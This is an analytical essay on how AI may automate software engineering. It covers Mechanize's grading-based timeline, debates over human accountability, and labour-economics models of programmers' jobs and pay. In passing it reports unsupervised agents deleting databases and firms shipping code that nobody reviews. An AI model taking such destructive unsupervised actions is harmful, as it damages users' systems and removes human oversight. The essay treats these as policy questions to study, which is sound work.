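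They still think full automation is possible, but they expect it to come late, partly because they define it as the point when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. Engineers whose coding is automated can move into planning, testing, product management or running a team, so AI would have to do those jobs too. That would take what they call a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can replace a person in any job done remotely. An AI that good would already have taken over much other office work. They therefore predict that software engineering will be among the first white-collar jobs that AI changes and among the last that it fully automates, at a "surprisingly late point in time".

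### Who benefits from the argument, and who else agrees

Mechanize builds practice environments for reinforcement learning and sells them to the leading AI companies. Its product is valuable if progress depends on well-graded tasks, and buyers apparently think it is. Google was in talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the company of about 35 people (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). In September, the Chinese news site 新浪网 (2026, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed a deal to hire the start-up's talent, and that Tamay Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August.

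Beckett (2026), a production engineer with nothing to sell in this market, describes the same pattern in *A World Model for Operations*. He argues that AI learned to code well because a machine can easily compile and test a program a million times. Production engineers keep live systems running, and that work provides no such feedback. Whether a live system is working correctly depends on many things at once and changes over time, and engineers usually find out that something is wrong from an incident.

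Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* provides the clearest support from evidence about AI's capabilities, although its author concluded that AI would advance sooner than he had thought. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the tasks needed little original thinking and the results were easy and inexpensive to check. By contrast, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in November. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but a gap of this kind would follow from Mechanize's argument.

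Mechanize's own showpiece, described in *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026), is on the easy side. Models had to write from scratch a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates the handheld games console. The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses always produce the same pictures. The graders recorded button presses from real games, fed them to the model's emulator and to a trusted one, and compared the two frame by frame. The clinics haven't decided what they want from the text-message feature, so a grader has no trusted copy to compare it with.

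### What Mechanize now grades

The boundary between work that is easy to grade and work that is hard to grade has moved since 2025. In an undated guide for job applicants, Mechanize describes practice tasks in which an agent has to question a simulated customer, follow the conventions of an existing codebase or look for faults in a feature without a list of what to find. The graders combine ordinary tests with a checklist that another AI applies to the work. They are meant to catch failures such as an agent settling an ambiguity in a way its users would not have approved, when it should have asked. The task with the clinics would be very similar.

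Tests are reliable graders, but the task's author has to spell out the request in more detail than a real customer would. AI graders can handle a vague request but don't always give the same work the same mark. An engineer takes about a week to make one task, and most of that effort goes into checking the grader. At that rate, a company of 35 people would make fewer than 2,000 tasks a year even if every employee did nothing else.

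This supports a late date but also suggests how it could come sooner. Mechanize has begun using AI to automate parts of its task-making, so better agents should produce better training tasks. An AI that judges maintainability well enough to train other models could also review code at a software company. Each improvement in grading therefore reduces the human work in the layer that Narayanan and Kapoor call delivery. Some judgements that seem to need a long wait could have quick substitutes. For example, a grader could tell a second agent to make ten further changes to the finished code and score the first agent on how hard they were.

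Realistic practice might still not be enough. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy real ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. A simulated customer has a hidden list of wishes written by the task's author, while real customers such as the dental clinics may disagree with each other and change their minds when they see the feature.

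### The founders' dates

In 2025 Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected an AI able to do everything people do remotely around 2045. Besiroglu said he expected it about five years, or 20 per cent, sooner. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* gives slightly different estimates from a *New York Times* interview, with 20 to 30 years for both men and 10 to 20 for Matthew Barnett.

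In the Patel interview, Besiroglu reasoned from the pace of the previous decade, when AI gained a major ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, about once every three years. Over that period, the computing power used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or about three for each new ability. He thought it could grow by only three or four more before training consumed a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more major ability, but he listed several that might still be missing, including coherence over long periods, independent action, and a full grasp of images and sound. The remaining abilities would take longer to arrive once growth in computing power slows.

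The argument's weak point is its count of missing abilities, because nobody knows how many there are or whether they will arrive separately. Agents have also become much better at long tasks since the interview. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares how well-known forecasters have changed their minds. Besiroglu was an exception to the general move towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. Every forecaster who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The founders' post of May 2026 gives no new date, but it predicts that automating software engineering will be one of the most valuable uses of language models "in the coming years". That prediction is compatible with the last of the work being automated in 2045, so reading it as a revision would be a mistake.

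### Whether AI could take over the decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more and more of the decisions that engineers make now, but argue that human work will then move up a level. For example, once an AI can choose a sensible cancellation rule for a booking company, every rival can have the same rule, and it stops winning customers. People then turn to a question that AI can't yet settle, perhaps whether the company should also sell to vets. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

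This reply holds only if a higher question always exists and people always answer it better than AI does. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is a forecast about AI, and the sandwich was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary. If an AI became better than a company's managers at choosing markets, a rival that let it choose would tend to win. The reply also doesn't establish how many people the higher questions will occupy. A firm may need forty engineers to settle the details of forty features but only three people to choose which markets to enter.

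A better defence is that engineers make most of their decisions while doing something else. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that people use high-level skills throughout the working day without listing them as tasks, and forget them when they estimate what AI has left to learn. An engineer fixing the October clock fault may notice that the booking system stores every time in the wrong format, and decide that this matters more than the reminders. Erdil made the same point to Patel about travel agents, who spend little of their day booking flights. This counts against Cotra's suggestion that large projects divide into parts that agents can finish separately, because engineers notice such problems between the parts. But AI lacks this skill or has it only weakly, so the argument supports Mechanize's case for a late date better than a permanent role for people.

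Practitioners disagree about how far AI has come with these layers. Willison (2026), a developer who writes widely about AI coding, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI already helps him decide and verify. He thinks his value now comes from how deeply he understands the problems and the solutions agents build. The investor Tunguz, by contrast, cites figures in which people's time reviewing code fell by 30 per cent while total code contributions rose 5.8-fold. If both are totals for the same company, people spent about an eighth as much time reviewing a given amount of code. Either AI had made reviewers much quicker, or they were letting more code through unread. Tunguz is arguing for "software factories", which run with little human involvement, so he has probably chosen successful examples.

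### Whether someone has to answer for the code

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people will remain accountable for software. Today's AI makes so many mistakes that a company would risk its existence by shipping important code it had neither tested nor understood. Even if AI became reliable, societies could choose to keep people in charge through norms, law and policy. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

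The first reason is a technical limit, which weakens as AI improves. Engineers do much of their checking today because agents make mistakes, which fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than its capabilities. The second reason is a convention. Liability law and industry-specific rules already support it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen them, but it will last only as long as people keep choosing it.

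Existing law also requires less than the argument needs. If the text-message feature reveals a teenager's appointment, the clinic can pursue the booking company whether or not an engineer read the code. The company decides how many engineers to employ to lower its risk, and with a reliable enough AI and good insurance it might employ very few. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator. When a lift fails now, passengers hold the building's owner or the maintenance firm responsible, though the operators' jobs are gone. Similarly, one crane operator does the lifting that once took a crowd of labourers.

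Some employers are already trying to do without human review. *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) discusses "dark factories", where software is produced without anyone reading the code, and the example of StrongDM, a security company. Willison also says that the bottleneck has moved to testing. A dark factory needs people to work out what would count as proof that the software works, but it may need fewer of them than a company where people read every change.

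One objection is that human supervision costs too much to last. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that disasters caused by unsupervised agents, such as deleted databases, make headlines because they are rare, and that these stories teach other companies to be careful. This is partly fair, but when a firm stops reviewing its internal reporting tools and suffers no harm, that doesn't make headlines either, and its competitors notice the savings. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody is measuring how often companies use AI on high-stakes work with poor supervision, and call this one of the most critical gaps in the data.

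Supervision will probably last longest where failures do serious damage and outsiders can inspect the process, as in banking or medical devices, and end first for software that only its maker uses. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, an essay on Fowler's website, describes a similar arrangement, in which employees who are not engineers build software through agents while experts judge when it is safe to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect other professions to take over software work, because building software well takes skilled judgement and accountability. Even if they are right, one expert might oversee the work of a great many non-engineers.

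### Observations that would count against each version

The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be if makers of payment or medical records systems spent several years releasing changes that no engineer had reviewed, without more failures than before and without losing customers or insurers. A fall in the total hours people spend deciding and checking would also count against it, even if those tasks filled a growing share of each remaining engineer's day. A rise in the share of code that AI writes would not, because they expect it. Nor would layoffs alone, which they think companies often blame on AI for show. If agents became more reliable than human reviewers and companies still reviewed everything, that would be strong evidence for their view, but this hasn't had a chance to happen yet.

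Mechanize's version is easier to check because it makes a claim about the order in which jobs are automated. The claim would be wrong if software companies stopped needing anyone with software expertise while most accountants, lawyers and administrators still did their own work. Reaching the Automated Coder milestone would not settle the matter, since a company could do so and still rely on people to choose products and talk to customers. If agents trained mainly on easily graded tasks could run a large system for a year, handling vague requests and keeping the code in good order, that would count against the claim that hard-to-grade skills need their own training data.

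Besiroglu told Patel he would move his date substantially earlier if an AI could download a newly released game it had never seen and play it to the end, or if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion, about 25 times its annualised rate at the end of 2025. But if AI companies bought rich, well-graded practice tasks in large numbers and their agents still needed supervision, the agents would be missing something other than data, and 2045 might be too early.

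## How demand for programmers and their pay could rise before they fall

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the founders of Mechanize about how long people will keep doing part of an engineer's job. While people still do part of it, cheaper software could either increase or reduce the number of programmers needed, and economists have worked out what determines which happens. Jobs and pay could rise while AI does part of the work, then fall when customers run out of software to order or when AI takes over the last human tasks. In that case, a good job market for programmers next year would be a poor guide to the market in ten years.

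### When cheaper software means more programmers

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition in a few lines. Let *A* be output per worker and *w* the wage. If companies compete and labour is their only cost, a unit of software sells for *w*/*A*. Customers buy a quantity *D*, which depends on that price, and producing it takes *D*/*A* workers. A rise in *A* therefore cuts the number of workers needed for each unit, but it also lowers the price, so customers buy more units. With a fixed wage and a constant price elasticity of demand *e*, employment changes in proportion to

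A^(*e* − 1).

If output per programmer doubles, employment rises by 41 per cent when *e* is 1.5 and falls by 29 per cent when *e* is 0.5.

If the number of programmers can't change for a few years because training takes time, pay adjusts instead of employment. The same equations then give a wage proportional to A^((*e* − 1)/*e*), so doubling output raises pay by 26 per cent at an elasticity of 1.5 and halves it at 0.5. Many programmers would leave before accepting half their pay, so a real downturn would combine lower pay with fewer jobs.

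The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because agents cost money and companies may keep part of any saving as profit. Suppose output per programmer doubles, but half the saving goes on AI bills or profit. The price falls by 25 per cent instead of 50, and at an elasticity of 1.5 employment falls by 23 per cent instead of rising by 41. Keeping employment steady would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

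AI can also fill the new positions that growth creates. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, a level at which employment would grow under Bessen's formula. About 60 per cent of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring, and the rest from layoffs. The rise in unemployment is close to zero only at elasticities of 4 and 8, where it is 0.7 and 0.3 points.

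People who expect cheaper software to create jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that for the paradox to apply to jobs, demand must respond strongly to price and the technology must be a poor substitute for the people doing the work. Bessen's model assumes the second condition. It covers technology that makes workers more productive, and he considers it rare for automation to replace labour completely.

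### How demand runs out

Bessen studied why employment in some industries grew for decades as their machines improved, then collapsed as the machines kept improving. Output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 to 16,000. Employment in the steel and car industries also rose and then fell. Foreign trade explains some of the losses, especially since the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of them to technology and changing demand. Bessen (2018), an earlier version of the study, estimated the price elasticity of demand at between 2.13 and 6.77 in the industries' early years and between 0.02 and 0.16 about a century later.

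His explanation is that cloth has many uses, which are worth different amounts to buyers. People will pay a lot for their first set of clothes but much less for curtains. When cloth is expensive, most uses cost more than they are worth, so a price cut makes many more of them worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap, people already buy it for most uses, so further price cuts add little demand.

The dental clinics could likewise run out of features they want. Suppose they order every feature that is worth more to them than its price, and that these values follow an exponential distribution, with many features worth little and a few worth a lot. In the table below, programmers' output doubles with each row, which halves the price.

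| Price of a feature, as a multiple of the average wish's value | Share of wishes the clinics order | Programming hours (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 100 |
| 2 | 14% | 370 |
| 1 | 37% | 500 |
| 1/2 | 61% | 410 |
| 1/4 | 78% | 270 |
| 1/8 | 88% | 150 |
| 1/16 | 94% | 80 |

With this distribution, the elasticity equals the number in the first column, so hours peak when the cost of a feature equals the average value of a wish. Bessen proves that for several other common distributions, including the normal, demand is also elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

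Nobody knows which row software is on, but AI could move it down the table quickly. Output per worker in cotton textiles grew by about 3 per cent a year, so it doubled roughly every 23 years. If AI doubled output per programmer every two years, it would double five times in a decade, about as many times as it did in cotton over the whole nineteenth century. Programmers could then see both the boom and the decline within one career.

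Demand for software might take longer to saturate than demand for cloth did, because customers think of new requests once they see what works. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds that agents could keep adapting a program to changing needs, whereas today's software stays largely as its makers released it. The paper leaves open whether demand will grow faster than costs fall.

Bank tellers are a common example of a job that survived automation. According to Bessen's figures, repeated in Quartz (2026), cash machines cut the number of tellers at an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper, so banks opened 43 per cent more of them in cities. Together, these figures imply about 7 per cent fewer urban tellers, so the extra branches offset most of the loss.

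### Why the remaining work becomes more valuable

If coding is 30 per cent of the work, which is more than most surveys find, then by the bottleneck formula even instant coding would make the whole job only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Employment would then rise by 20 per cent if the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and fall by 16 per cent if it is 0.5. Within that range, coding agents alone would cause neither a boom nor a collapse in employment while people do the other 70 per cent at the old speed. But each hour of the remaining work would produce 1.43 times as much finished software as an hour of work did before, so it would be worth more to an employer.

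The remaining work becomes even more valuable if one bad part can spoil the whole. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partially works.

Suppose an engineer does five tasks for a software release, each of which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the release is worthless if any task fails. The release succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the engineer takes more care in working out what customers want, and so raises that task's success rate to 95 per cent, the release's chance of success rises by 3.3 percentage points. If AI does three of the other tasks with 99 per cent reliability, the same extra care adds 4.4 points. It is worth a third more, even though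 the engineer now does only two of the five tasks.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model workers who concentrate on their remaining tasks when some are automated. They conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that indices which add up a job's automatable tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace.

The gains may come in jumps. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one automated chain. For example, an agent that writes code but can't test it has to hand the work back to a person after every attempt. Once it can do both, nobody needs to step in between attempts, so a small improvement in the AI saves a lot of human time.

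Bottlenecks in a customer's business also limit how much software it will buy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that US output would rise by only about 2 per cent if AI could, with infinite productivity, do everything software now does. A dental clinic with perfect booking software still has the same number of dentists and chairs. The estimate is evidence against unlimited demand for software, but it covers only tasks that software already does, and many hopes for AI concern new tasks.

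### How each stage would affect junior and senior engineers

At first, AI only assists programmers, as autocomplete and chat did. Output per programmer rises modestly, and if demand for software is elastic, employers want more programmers. In experiments, novices gain the most speed, which should narrow the pay gap between juniors and seniors. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) find that in many of the cases they model, inequality among workers first falls and then rises as automation improves.

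Coding tools that make junior programmers faster do not necessarily increase demand for them. Raymond and Dillon list three effects of the tools on hiring: a firm may produce more software, may need fewer people for the software it already makes, and may move tasks between roles. Moving tasks seems to have hurt juniors seeking code-heavy work at firms that adopted Copilot, and those firms also raised their requirements for experienced recruits. At this stage, the tools help juniors who already have a job but hurt people looking for their first one.

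Next, agents write the code while people specify and check it. Senior engineers probably gain most at this stage, because they already do much of the specifying and checking, and each hour of that work now produces more software. Junior engineers lose the small, well-defined changes they used to learn from. If employers stop training juniors, experienced engineers will eventually become scarce, which would raise their pay further for as long as employers need them.

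Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give a reason to doubt that pay and jobs will rise together. They find that when automation removed an occupation's simpler tasks, wages rose and employment fell, but when it removed the expert tasks, more people could do the job, so wages fell and employment rose. The study followed more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. In that summary, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose pay fell and whose numbers grew greatly after satellite navigation made their knowledge of the streets less valuable.

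Writing a routine function is among the simpler parts of a senior engineer's job. Automating it should raise pay and reduce the number of such jobs, unless demand for software grows enough to offset the reduction. For engineers whose main asset is fluency in a difficult programming language, AI should lower pay and increase the number of jobs, because it makes that fluency less necessary. Autor and Thompson treat these effects as separate from changes in the amount of work, so their findings are compatible with Bessen's. But their findings mean that elastic demand alone doesn't guarantee higher pay.

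Finally, AI takes over the last human tasks. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than AI costs for the same work, so if AI does an engineer's day's work for $1,000, an engineer can earn at most $1,000 for it. This cap may fall fast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of solving at least 60 per cent of a standard set of coding exercises fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025. At that rate, the price of a day's engineering would fall from $1,000 to about $26 in eight months. But coding exercises are much easier than an engineer's whole job, and a shortage of computing power could keep the price up for some time.

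### A wage that rises until shortly before it collapses

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages rising and then falling across an entire economy. They rank tasks by how hard they are for a machine. Machines can do every task below a certain difficulty, only people can do the rest, and the threshold keeps rising. The tasks are complements, so output needs all of them. At first, each advance lets machines do more tasks and people concentrate on fewer, and wages rise because labour is the scarce input. Eventually people crowd into so few tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. Wages then fall until a person is paid only what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

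In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much machine capacity as labour, and the tasks are strong complements. Their formulas then give these wages:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage (no automation = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

In this example, wages rise almost sevenfold and then lose about 85 per cent of their value while automation advances by nine percentage points. Workers would see their pay only rise until shortly before the collapse. The example holds the number of machines fixed. When Korinek and Suh let people save and build more machines, wages stay higher for longer, but they still collapse once machines can do everything. If enough difficult tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

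In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run split of income also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, the machine owners' share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive nearly everything. If machines can do every task, the owners' share rises to 100 per cent. In the model, if automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so strong demand for programmers in the 2020s can't show which case will occur.

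Both models describe a whole economy, of which programmers are a small part. If AI took over software engineering but not nursing or plumbing, most programmers would leave rather than accept an 85 per cent pay cut, so the decline would mainly be in the number of programmers. Pay elsewhere might still be rising. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would still raise average US wages, even as it reduced workers' share of national income, which had already fallen from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Higher pay elsewhere would help programmers who retrained, although Bessen (2019) warns in *Automation and Jobs* that moves to new industries and occupations can be disruptive.

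Senior engineers have the most to lose at this point, because their high pay depends on the last tasks left to humans. Some may still keep that pay. When Korinek and Suh extend their model to workers of differing skill, they find that an ever smaller group of "superstar" workers can earn more and more while most people's labour loses value. They also show that wages can hold up if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as being a judge. Narayanan and Kapoor's accountable engineers would have such jobs if law and custom continued to require them.

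### What earlier programming tools did to employment

The best historical evidence for elastic demand is that programmers have automated much of their own work before, and their numbers still grew. In 1957 IBM released a compiler for Fortran, which let people write something close to a formula instead of writing machine instructions one at a time. Other high-level languages followed, such as COBOL, C and Python. Shared libraries then let programmers install ready-made code for tasks such as sending text messages or converting time zones. The United States probably had at most tens of thousands of programmers when Fortran appeared, and by May 2025 it had nearly two million software developers, programmers and testers.

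Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1987 and 2017 the US publishing industry, which includes software, automated about 3.2 per cent of its remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, by 2017 machines would have taken over roughly three-fifths of the tasks that people did in 1987. The figure is only a rough guide, because an AI tool estimated which tasks were automated.

This history doesn't show that cheaper programming caused the growth. Computers became far cheaper and more common over the same decades, so demand for programs would have risen sharply even if writing them had remained as laborious as in 1957. People also had to do the extra work that earlier tools created. Unlike a compiler, a coding agent can do a good part of a new project itself.

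Spending on computers shows a less encouraging pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, information technology's share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously throughout. When something gets much cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, demand is probably inelastic. The rise and fall also resembles the pattern in the industries Bessen studied. However, this share is income paid to the owners of computers, not to programmers, and businesses may have used some of their savings on hardware to hire people to program it.

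### How much new software people are building

The amount of new software has grown quickly since coding agents became widely available in early 2025. Malo and colleagues tracked new packages of reusable code that programmers publish for others. On PyPI, the main site for Python code, the number of new packages grew by 26 per cent a year before ChatGPT, by 1 per cent a year from then until January 2025, and by 23 per cent a year afterwards. For the Rust language, the figures were 39, 19 and 123 per cent. On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers uploaded changes 80 per cent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with an average annual rise of 15 per cent before that.

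These figures show that supply has grown, but they are weaker evidence about demand. Most of this software is free, and a package that nobody installs meets no demand. PyPI's growth has only returned to about its rate before ChatGPT, and spam can inflate such counts. Malo and colleagues also cite a study by Demirer and others (not the one on chains) that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

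Some of the new software comes from people working outside their speciality. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub before and after each first used Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Developers who had kept to a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. About two-thirds of the rise remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every change that Claude had helped write.

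The timing of adoption may explain part of the jump, because a developer who is about to start a project in Rust has a good reason to install an agent that month. Quispe and Xu therefore call their results associations, not settled causal effects. They also say that developers can now deliver working code in these languages by directing and checking an agent, but they do not claim that the developers have learned to write it unaided. This affects demand because projects that once had to wait for a specialist can now go ahead, and it affects pay because specialists in a particular language face more competition from other programmers.

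There is much less evidence about people who aren't programmers. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million per quarter in 2023 and 2024, but accounts don't show their owners' professions. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who directed an agent in writing scientific software and caught an invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests. The physicist could judge the results without being a professional programmer, but many people who ask an agent for an app can't judge what it produces.

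### When customers build their own software

Software output could also grow without creating work for programmers. If the dental chain can ask an agent for a text-message feature, it may not need the booking company. Demand for software might then be very elastic while demand for programmers is not.

Malo and colleagues compare a customer's costs of buying software and building it. The cost of buying covers the subscription, connecting the product to other systems, administering it and being locked in to the vendor. The cost of building covers the initial work, checking it, moving the data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. Agents clearly reduce the cost of the initial work, but it is less certain that they reduce the rest.

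Vendors also benefit from cheaper coding, and they can spread the cost over many customers. If the booking company spends $50,000 on a feature and sells it to 500 dental chains, the feature costs $100 per chain. If agents make building a hundred times cheaper, a chain that builds its own pays $500, while the booking company's cost falls to $1 per chain. Building your own makes sense mainly when a vendor charges far more than its costs, or when a customer needs something unusual or only a small part of a large product. Even customers who never build anything can bargain for a lower price by threatening to build their own.

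So far, customers have decided against some software purchases but have not left vendors in large numbers. In a McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 77.3 per cent of developers who build software for their own organisation said they made small scripts, and only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing a paid vendor. Purchased packages rose from 46.3 per cent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 per cent in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. But the national accounts value in-house software by what developers are paid, so they would not show the extra output if a team built twice as much for the same salaries.

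An attempt to replace commercial software can start fast and still be far from finished. In early October 2026 an open-source project called the Craft suite set out to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other products. It produced 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days, and at least 61 per cent of its changes credited an AI as co-author. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is half ready for real work.

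Some customers who build their own software still use programmers. US software publishers employed about 653,000 people in August 2026, and even if all of them were developers, about three in five US software developers would work elsewhere, many of them on software for their employer's own use. When a bank's engineers replace a purchased tool, the work moves from the vendor's programmers to the bank's. Programmers as a whole lose work when a clinic manager or a sales team builds the replacement with agents alone. Lucid, a software company, says its product team built its own tool for researching customer accounts, but it also reports usage bills, code review, security work and uncertainty about who will maintain the tool. Until agents can handle review, security and maintenance, many customers who build their own software will still need an engineer.

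### What saturation would look like

Total spending is the most direct test of whether demand is saturating. When the price of software falls, customers spend more in total if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The total should cover everything businesses spend on creating and running software, including salaries, subscriptions and AI bills. If it shrank relative to the economy while building software kept getting cheaper, customers would be running out of software worth buying. If it grew while programmers' pay made up a shrinking share, demand would be strong but AI would be doing the new work. Falling vendor revenue alongside rising spending on AI tools would suggest that customers were building software for themselves.

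Malo and colleagues propose two checks on the possibility that customers will stop buying software. By 2028, surveys should show whether more than 18.6 per cent of in-house builders are replacing paid vendors. By 2031, the most exposed vendors should face more pressure than less exposed ones on their prices or on the number of users that customers pay for. Without such changes, it would be wrong to expect customers to stop buying.

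Bessen's account of cloth suggests some earlier signs of saturation. Price cuts would bring in few new customers, and new features would matter less and less to users. Another sign would be a growing number of applications competing for the same total hours of use, and Demirer and others may already have found the beginnings of this.

Slow growth in finished software would not be enough to show that demand is running out, because companies whose reviewers can't keep up with agents may deliver little more even when customers want much more. The length of the waiting list would help to show whether a company is short of capacity or demand. The booking company is short of capacity if the dental clinics are still waiting two years for their text-message feature, and short of demand if it has built everything they asked for and its salespeople are trying to think of something else to offer.

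## How slow adoption and retirement would stretch the transition

The models in which programmers' pay rises and then collapses assume that employers use each new tool as soon as it works. Real employers take longer because they have to approve the tool, fit it to software that may be thirty years old and reorganise their teams, and some of the people who understand the old software may leave before this work is done. A company that then needs fewer engineers can often wait for people to resign or retire. If most employers behave this way, programming jobs could take decades to disappear after AI becomes able to do them.

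### Why a working tool does not replace the worker at once

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, distinguish between what AI can do, what products make available, what workers use and what workers have handed over to AI. They measured delegation using about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for their agents and published on GitHub, which they matched to the official task lists of 748 occupations. Delegation followed AI's technical abilities more closely than chatbot use, but it dropped sharply in the best-paid and most educated occupations. They conclude that technical feasibility is necessary for adoption but doesn't explain where adoption happens. People who publish such files are mostly technical early adopters, so the drop is weak evidence about lawyers or surgeons.

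Suppose an agent that could do all the coding for the dental booking system went on sale tomorrow. It would read the company's source code and run commands on its computers, so the security staff would have to decide what it may access. In the United States, a company that stores patients' records also needs a written agreement with any supplier that handles them. The lawyers would want to know whether the supplier may keep the code and who pays if records leak.

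Even Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not give every engineer every tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes how a managed programme that began in late 2025 gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals. Soon after the end of April 2026, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to GitHub's own agent, Copilot CLI. The study does not give the reason, but it notes that these tools can cost a large organisation millions of dollars a year.

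Formal approval rules are a weaker barrier to adoption than they seem. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026), from a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity, finds that developers often use unapproved tools. But a developer who secretly uses an agent speeds up only their own work, and the employer can't plan smaller teams around a tool it hasn't approved.

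Old systems are a harder obstacle. Perhaps the booking company once promised its largest customer that one orthodontist's patients would never get automatic reminders, and an engineer added a line of code to skip them without recording why. An agent can find that line in seconds, but it can't tell from the code whether the promise still holds. If the engineer has retired and the account manager has moved on, nobody knows. Companies that lose staff before recording such rules may be unable to change their own software safely. Shrinking through departures makes this worse than planned layoffs would, because the company doesn't choose who goes and the people with the best offers tend to leave first.

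Companies also need time to reorganise. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and describe AI as amplifying the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. If every release at the booking company already waits two weeks for approval, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue. To benefit, the company has to change how it approves releases and decide who is responsible for failures. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on this question of responsibility.

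Even where access is easy, tools spread from person to person. Among Microsoft engineers who were free to try Copilot CLI, the strongest predictor of first use was whether colleagues under the same senior manager used it. If more than a quarter of them did, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216 per cent higher than if none did. If an engineer's direct manager used it, the odds were 82 per cent higher. Some of this is probably because the tool suits certain teams' work, rather than because engineers imitate their colleagues.

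### How far the tools have spread

Official surveys of US businesses show slow adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months. Estimates are higher when they count people instead of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a similar figure for firms, but also cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025. Many people evidently use AI at firms that report no use of it.

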